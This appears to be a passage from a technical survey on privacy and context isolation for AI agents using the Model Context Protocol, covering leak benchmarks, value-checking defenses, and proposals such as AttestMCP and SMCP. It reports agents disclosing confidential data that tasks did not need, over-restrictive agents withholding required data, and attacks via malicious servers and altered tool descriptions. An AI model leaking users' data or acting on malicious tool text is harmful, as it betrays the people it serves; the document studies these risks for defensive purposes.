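When Li and Xu gave 20 everyday tasks to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, 81% to 88% of the calls contained sensitive data that the tool did not need. With explicit privacy instructions, 36% to 76% did. AgentDAM, a 2025 benchmark, had already tested whether web agents use private information unnecessarily while completing tasks on shopping sites, GitLab and Reddit.

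The most recent large test, *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers models from 2026. It ran 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 office tasks in 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Google Docs, which the agents used through MCP tools. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a candidate, and the agent sends the hiring manager details from a confidential background check. The agents could complete every task without the protected data, and no instruction explicitly asked for it.

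| Agent | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Kimi K3 in OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

The results for Claude Opus 5 show that the software around a model also affects how much the model discloses. Agents protected obvious identifiers best, leaking on average 17.1% of the protected credit card details and 29.4% of Social Security numbers, compared with 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences.

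Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that encourage thorough answers, such as a request for a self-contained briefing. They then kept only tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked something. These rates therefore do not describe ordinary use, and the comparison between agents is more informative than the absolute rates.

### Checking each value before a call

Fu and Fu tested software that checks every value in a tool call before sending it. The software considers where the value came from, whether the task needs it, and whether the tool is an appropriate recipient, and sends the value only if all three support doing so. It asks the user about values that might be useful but lack permission, such as a phone number from a stored profile, and removes the rest.

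The test had 120 tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare and used four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.7-Code. The table gives averages over the models. The leak rate is the share of values that needed the user's permission or should have stayed private, but went to the tool without the user being asked.

| Protection | Leak rate, standard tasks | Leak rate, high-risk tasks | Tasks completed, standard | Tasks completed, high-risk |
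|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 76% | 97% | 97% |
| Privacy instruction | 4% | 4% | 75% | 69% |
| ArguShield | 9% | 6% | 97% | 97% |

The instruction prevented slightly more leaks but made the agents withhold data that the tools needed. ArguShield's completion rates assume that the user approves every request. If the user refused them all, completion would fall to about 93%. The check also reduced the share of tasks with a leak from 92% to 4% with the schemas of 26 real MCP servers. On 123 AgentDAM tasks, it reduced that share from 80% to 20%, while completion fell from 96.7% to 93.5%. These were ordinary tools, not ones written to extract data.

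*GapLeak* (2026) found a larger drop in task success on a manipulated website that did not give agents all the information they needed. Two instruction-based defenses lowered over-disclosure from 34.9% to about 10%, but task success fell from 50% to 31.7%. Agents with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 completed no tasks under the defenses because they filled required fields with entries such as "N/A", which the website rejected.

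### When more data gives a better result

Suppose Ana uses a wheelchair and asks her assistant to book a hotel. The booking tool works without information about her wheelchair, but it may then offer her a room she cannot enter. To prevent this, the assistant can request what the hotel has to provide, step-free access and a roll-in shower, without disclosing a diagnosis.

That request still suggests a disability. If the tool returns accessibility data for every hotel, the host can request the full list and filter it on Ana's computer. The search then reveals nothing about her, though the result is longer. Only the hotel she chooses learns what she needs. If the tool does not return such data, Ana has to choose between a better search and a more private one.

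The same conflict arises in small purchases. *SPILLage* (2026) studies oversharing by web agents. When its agents searched for halal protein powder, they included "lactose free" in the query. Those words reveal something about the buyer's health to the shop, but a buyer who cannot digest lactose would probably want them in the search.

### When an omission is dangerous

Suppose a patient's assistant orders ibuprofen through a pharmacy's tool, and the patient's record shows that they take warfarin, a blood thinner. The two drugs together can cause serious bleeding, so the pharmacist has to know about the warfarin. The order mentions only ibuprofen. If the tool has an optional field for other medicines, ToolMinimize's default rule would delete the warfarin entry, because without annotations it treats optional fields as unnecessary.

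Withholding too much was also the most common remaining error in Fu and Fu's test, at 43% of errors, compared with 39% for unnecessary questions and 18% for disclosing too much. Some of the tasks involve pharmacies and patient intake, but a completion rate gives a missing allergy the same weight as a missing appointment note.

For medical tools, a host should ask the user before removing anything that could affect treatment. If the user chooses not to share a field, the host should mark it as withheld instead of leaving it empty, so that a pharmacist has a reason to ask about other medicines and doesn't assume the patient takes none.

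### When harmless fields identify someone

A value can be harmless alone and revealing in combination. Take a city with a million residents and 100 postal districts. With 80 years of possible birth dates and two sexes, there are

100 × 29,200 × 2 = 5.84 million

combinations of district, birth date and sex. If residents were spread evenly at random, about 84% of them would be the only person with their combination. Three tools could each receive one of these facts for a good reason, and a company that ran all three could still identify Ana.

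Checks on single values miss what those values reveal together. Li and Xu calculate privacy cost by adding up separate items, and ArguShield also decides about each value separately. A host could record what each company has received and judge every new value against that record, but it may not know that two servers belong to the same company or that their operators exchange data.

### Who decides what is necessary

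The tool's developer knows best what the tool can use, but may profit from collecting more. The developer also writes the schema that states what the tool needs, so a host should not accept it without question. ToolMinimize, for example, flags any schema that marks every field as necessary. The model has the details of the task, but the leak rates show that it is unreliable at judging what to leave out.

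Users know their own preferences, but they often misjudge what a tool needs. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 203 people in the United States imagined training a future assistant. Each answered 20 questions about sharing data, with choices from "always share" to "never share". In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also requested data it did not need.

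When participants mistook unnecessary data for necessary data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. They still agreed 38% of the time when they recognized it as unnecessary. No participant made the appropriate choice for every item. Preferences also depended on the setting, with participants choosing "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment data but only 22.2% of financial data. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which uses the same answers, notes that people would share their location with one app but not another, so no single default suits everyone.

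Wu and colleagues then built a program that predicts a user's decisions from their earlier ones and from those of similar users. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it was highly confident. Without any history of the user's decisions, it was right 66.9% of the time. Such a program could greatly reduce the number of questions. But these figures measure how often it matched participants' choices, and the participants shared more than the tools needed, so a program that predicted their choices perfectly would have overshared too.

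Users can also write rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares such rules with user approval of every action and automatic review by a model. In its simulated workday of 18 actions, the reviewing model referred 10 to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user asked it to do. Permission to read the mailbox would not then count as permission to send its contents to a converter.

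Who should decide what to disclose to a tool depends on how much the right choice varies from case to case. Every currency conversion needs the same three values, so an administrator can write that rule once for everybody. But Ana should decide for herself whether a better choice of hotel rooms is worth telling a booking service about a wheelchair.

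## Whether the protocol, the host or a gateway should enforce isolation

To enforce an administrator's rule that a currency converter may receive only an amount and two currency codes, a program must inspect each call before it reaches the converter and be able to block it. If the rule depends on where data came from, the program also needs information about the data's source, such as whether the text in an argument came from the user's mail.

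### What each enforcer can see and block

| Enforcer | What it can observe | What it can block | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Nothing, because it is a set of rules for messages | Nothing directly, but it can require programs to reject certain messages | How a host assembles the model's context |
| Host | The user's request, all tool descriptions and results, and each call before it leaves | Any call, description or result | Direct reads by an unrestricted local server, and what a server does with data it has received |
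| Gateway | Messages that pass through it in readable form | Those messages | The conversation, the model's reasons, and traffic that takes another path |
| Server | Its own calls and the data it keeps | Its own calls, and the data it would return | Other servers' calls and the rest of the conversation |

Suppose the model copies an invoice message, including the API key, into a call to the converter. The mail server could have left the key out of its result, but it had no information about which tool the model would call next. The converter could reject the extra text only after receiving it.

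A gateway that carried both the mail search and the conversion could find the same key in both messages and block the second, but exact matching would fail if the model had encoded the key. A network gateway would also miss the search if the mail server ran on the user's computer, and it could not inspect arguments that the host had encrypted for the converter.

The host also can't reliably recognize reworded data, but it can avoid relying on detection by keeping the mail out of the context of the model that calls the converter.

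*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) assigns each of 49 attacks on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the first component that can prevent it. The paper treats the host as the last point at which software can check the model's decision before a tool runs. A registry, through which developers distribute servers, can act earlier but can inspect only what a developer submits. It would have missed the WhatsApp demonstration, in which a server changed its tool description after the user had approved it.

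Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, also place policy enforcement in the host. They note that ordinary firewalls cannot determine the intent behind a tool call, and that a person's approval in the host is often the only safeguard.

### The case for leaving isolation to the host

MCP's architecture document states that servers should be easy to build, so it assigns complicated coordination to hosts. Many servers are small programs that offer a few functions. If the protocol required a sensitivity label on every result, the developers of tens of thousands of servers would have to classify their data, even for servers that only report the weather.

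Tools are also more useful when users can combine them freely. The developer of a mail server cannot foresee whether a user will want to convert an amount, save it or send it to an accountant, but the host has the user's request. Maloyan and Namiot, who want stronger protection in the protocol, accept that MCP was deliberately designed to favor combining tools and that this choice has real benefits. But they argue that users should have to consent to it, and they object that the specification gives users no way to configure isolation.

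Web standards offer a precedent for this division of work. Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which by default stops a script on one website from reading the user's data on another, such as their mail. HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, does not enforce this separation. Web standards define what counts as the same origin for all browsers and specify headers that let a site permit exceptions. MCP has a general isolation principle but no boundary defined this precisely.

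In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) compares MCP with the early web, saying that both began with flexible, underspecified designs that left developers free to build what they wanted but unsure how to use them safely.

Supporters of host enforcement also point out that a field in a message can't guarantee how the program that wrote it will behave. Model Context Protocol (2026) makes this argument in a March post on tool annotations, which are optional fields that describe a tool's behavior. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. A host can use annotations from a trusted server to decide when to ask for confirmation, but the post recommends network controls or sandboxing to guarantee that a tool cannot leak data.

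### Fewer features in the core protocol

The July 2026 revision moved more work out of the protocol by deprecating three features. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the replacements for Roots, and the Agentic AI Foundation describes the replacements for the other two features.

| Feature | What it did | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | The client told a server which directories to work in | Paths in tool arguments, resource addresses or the server's configuration |
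| Sampling | A server asked the host to run its model on a prompt | The server calls a model provider itself |
| Logging | A server sent log messages through MCP | The standard error channel, or the monitoring standard OpenTelemetry |

Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* says all three have low adoption. The Agentic AI Foundation welcomes the deprecations as a signal of a more focused core, with a separate place for features that still need to develop. Extensions provide that place, and those for events, long-running tasks and skills all became final in 2026.

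Roots came closest to isolation because it helped define the boundaries of a workspace. But telling a server which directories to use does not prevent it from opening others, so a host that wants to enforce those boundaries needs a sandbox even if it uses Roots.

Ending sampling has mixed effects on privacy. Servers lose the option to request context from every other server. But sampling also let the host inspect a server's prompt and refuse to run it. A server that calls a model provider itself can send the user's data to another company without the host detecting it.

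The same revision also added a control that only a protocol can impose on everyone. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), servers can now ask for more information only in reply to a call, so the host can trace every such request to its call.

### The case for protocol-level measures

Developers apply optional protections unevenly. Many servers have no annotations, according to the Model Context Protocol's March post, and clients differ in how strictly they follow the cautious defaults for such servers. At the time, no MCP client showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The nearest equivalent in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

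Maloyan and Namiot found a similar problem with sampling in Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue. None of these hosts distinguished a server's prompts from the user's own, although they could have, because each client is connected to only one server. Maloyan and Namiot therefore argue that the protocol should require the distinction instead of leaving it to each developer.

In other cases, the host lacks the information. It can identify the mail server as the source of a result, but it may be unable to determine whether a message in that result came from a colleague or a stranger. The server would have to supply this in a form that every host can interpret. In the GitHub attack, for example, labels based only on the server would not have been enough.

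Maloyan and Namiot also tried to measure how much MCP itself contributes to attacks by running the same tools and malicious text through MCP and through direct function calls. Attacks that spread from one server to another succeeded 61.3% of the time with MCP and 19.7% without it. When one server was malicious, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time if it was the only server and 78.3% if it was one of five.

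The second result suggests that each added server increases the risk, at least for the 2024 models in the test. The first is weak evidence against the protocol, because a model reads the text that a host puts in its context, not the MCP messages that delivered it. If another host built the same context without MCP, the model should be about as vulnerable, so the gap probably reflects differences between the two test setups.

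### AttestMCP

AttestMCP, the extension that Maloyan and Namiot propose, combines proof of a server's identity with a rule about moving data between servers:

1. A certificate authority verifies who operates a server and signs a certificate listing the types of feature it may offer, such as tools or resources.
2. Each message includes the server's name, the time, a random number and an HMAC, which is a check value calculated from the message and a secret key.
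3. The client rejects a message if the HMAC is wrong, the message is more than 30 seconds old or the random number has appeared before.
4. Each sampling request carries a tag that identifies the server it came from.
5. Data can move from one server to another only if the user allows it.

Companies that make hosts would run the certificate authorities and recognize each other's certificates. A commercial operator would prove control of its web domain, and an open-source developer would link the certificate to an account at a package registry. If an attacker took over such an account, the authority would have four hours to revoke the certificate.

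The checks add a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a message, or 2.4 milliseconds once the client has stored the result of the certificate check. A model typically takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to respond, so the added delay is not a serious objection.

AttestMCP lowered the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4% in the tests. Maloyan and Namiot tested the extension as a whole, so the result does not show how much the certificates and signed messages contributed. They built it as a layer added to the client, which is part of the host. A host could ask before moving data between servers even if no server had a certificate.

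Signing a message proves who sent it and that nobody has changed it, but does not hide its content. It would help against an impostor mail server or a gateway that altered the real server's results. It would not stop the converter's author, who could get a valid certificate for offering tools and then request the source text in a signed description. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that AttestMCP does not stop malicious content from a properly authorized server.

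Adoption is another weakness. Hosts would at first accept unsigned servers with a warning, so that existing servers would keep working. If most servers stayed unsigned, users would have little reason to choose a stricter setting.

### SMCP

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMCP*, propose a larger extension with four main parts:

- **Identity:** A registry gives every user, agent, server and data source a 32-character code and a digital credential.
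- **Security context:** A record attached to each call identifies the user and any agents acting for them, and states the risk level and the sensitivity of the data. It is separate from the context that the model reads.
- **Policy:** A policy engine permits the call, denies it, or permits it with conditions such as masking part of the result.
- **Audit:** A signed log records the call, the decision and the reasons for it.

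In their example, an analyst's agent requests sales figures from a company tool. The tool's description allows long-term storage of the results but forbids adding them to the agent's memory or using them to train a model. Such terms would set rules for data the host has already received, but they would work only if the host followed them.

SMCP protects a tool from an unauthorized agent better than it protects a user from a malicious tool. In the workflow Hou and colleagues describe, the tool service receives the call before it consults the policy engine. This check can keep the sales figures from the wrong person, but in the invoice task, the converter would already have the API key when the check began. The host would therefore need its own check before sending the call.

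SMCP also attaches its security context to a session. MCP no longer has sessions, so each request would now have to carry that context. Hou and colleagues support their design with worked examples and a table matching risks to features, but they give no attack rates that could be compared with AttestMCP's.

### Where the guidance places defenses

The NSA's May 2026 guidance concludes that MCP provides no way to isolate services well enough for privacy and security. It warns that servers with no connection to each other can still receive information that a client shares too freely, and that long-lived or overlapping contexts can mix data from different tasks.

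Most of the NSA's recommendations are nevertheless for the organizations that deploy MCP:

- Group tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, and use local servers for private data.
- Limit the outside addresses that tools can reach with a filtering proxy.
- Do not forward an argument to another component if its source is unclear.
- Sign sensitive messages, and include an expiry time and protection against replay.

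In the invoice task, the first recommendation would put the mail server in a private group and the converter in a public one, but somebody would still have to write an exception for the amount. The NSA also advises caution with security proxies designed for MCP, which it considers immature. Its guidance is based on the November 2025 specification, so it does not cover the new way servers request information.

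The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, approved *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* in January 2026. The guidance lists "context isolation" as a control against the confusion of data with instructions, but its chapter on controls does not explain how to achieve it. The only MCP feature it names under sandboxing and isolation is Roots, which has since been deprecated.

CoSAI also recommends sandboxing servers that access the user's computer and giving each tool a single, narrow purpose. For organizations that cannot accept the risk of a dangerous call, it recommends hosts whose confirmation prompts ordinary users cannot turn off. It advises against relying on the user alone because of approval fatigue.

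Rostamzadeh and colleagues examined where 13 existing products place their defenses and judged which attacks each product's design could detect, block or limit. The table shows the best coverage any single product achieved for each layer.

| Layer | Best coverage | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and supply chain | 100% | ToolHive |
| Server and tool execution | 50% | MCP Guardian, ToolHive |
| Transport | 50% | MCP-Gateway |
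| Model | 44% | MCIP-Guardian, MCP-Guard |
| Host | 38% | MCP-Gateway |
| Client | 36% | MCP Guardian, MCP-Defender, AIM-MCP |

They conclude that developers often put defenses where tools are easiest to inspect rather than where a program has enough information and authority to stop an attack. The low figure for hosts fits this view. Their first recommendation is stronger enforcement in the host, through policy checks, narrower permissions and better records.

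The percentages are unreliable. They describe what a design might cover, not how many attacks a product stopped. The study's attack-by-attack table does not support ToolHive's 100%. According to the study's text, only MCP-Gateway covers any transport attacks, but the summary table lists 25% coverage for two other products.

### Current proposals for MCP

SEP-1913 is a proposal to add trust and sensitivity labels to MCP. Staff at GitHub and OpenAI wrote it after running into gaps while operating MCP services. According to a summary on the discussion page for SEP-1862, a related proposal, a server could mark a result as sensitive, private, possibly malicious, or from an open source such as the web, and could record where the result came from. Each item in a list of search results could have its own labels. Requests could also carry labels, and sensitivity labels would persist as the agent continued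 to work.

Item labels would address the mixed data in the GitHub attack, because the server could mark private code and a stranger's comment differently. The host would still have to act on the labels. If it applied them to one shared context, label creep would also be a problem.

SEP-1913 was still a draft in March 2026. It does not appear in Model Context Protocol's index of 46 accepted or final proposals, whose newest entry dates from October 5. None of the titles in the index mentions data labels or context isolation. A developer using the name kapil8811 has already submitted a Python library for SEP-1913 that also lets a server declare where a tool's inputs and outputs go.

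The Model Context Protocol project's Tool Annotations Interest Group and Security Interest Group share responsibility for SEP-1913. The project limits the Tool Annotations group to nonbinding recommendations. The Security group's charter covers process isolation and the handling of secrets for local servers.

In March, the project's roadmap listed deeper security and authorization work as "On the Horizon", outside its four main priorities. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026) announced five new priority areas in August and mentioned agent identity as one of the topics that had become a priority. Better identity would help a server determine who is calling, but the host would still need a way to determine which data it may send.

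### What a standard could carry

| Information | What a message could carry | What the host would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The author of each item, such as an email's sender | Keep the origin attached to the item and treat a stranger's text as untrusted |
| Sensitivity | A level or category, such as private or financial | Restrict later calls that depend on the item |
| Permitted destinations | The servers or people who may receive the item | Compare the list with the recipient before sending a call |
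| Expiry | The time after which recipients should stop using the item | Delete its own copy, since it cannot make a server delete one |

During the original discussion of tool annotations, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information it could not trust. For data labels, the answer depends on whether the label adds or removes restrictions. If an unknown server marks its own data as private, the host can safely obey, because a false label would at worst block a legitimate task. If the server marks the data as trusted or free to share, the host should ignore the label unless it has another reason to trust the server. Under this rule, the converter's author could not remove restrictions that the mail server had placed on the invoices.

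Only the host can decide which tool descriptions and results share a context, check arguments before sending them, and ask the user about exceptions. A standard could require it to do these things. MCP now requires conformance tests before a technical proposal becomes final, and such a test could check isolation from the outside. The test would connect a host to two test servers, have the first return a secret labeled private, and check whether the second received it.

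Running this test on many hosts, with and without labels, would help settle how much the protocol should do. If separate contexts alone kept the secret safe, labels would add little for data from different servers. A second version, with public and private data on the same server, would show whether hosts need item labels to distinguish the two. Researchers would also have to measure how accurately ordinary developers label their data. If hosts often ignored accurate labels, as many do with tool annotations, that would be a reason to require enforcement.
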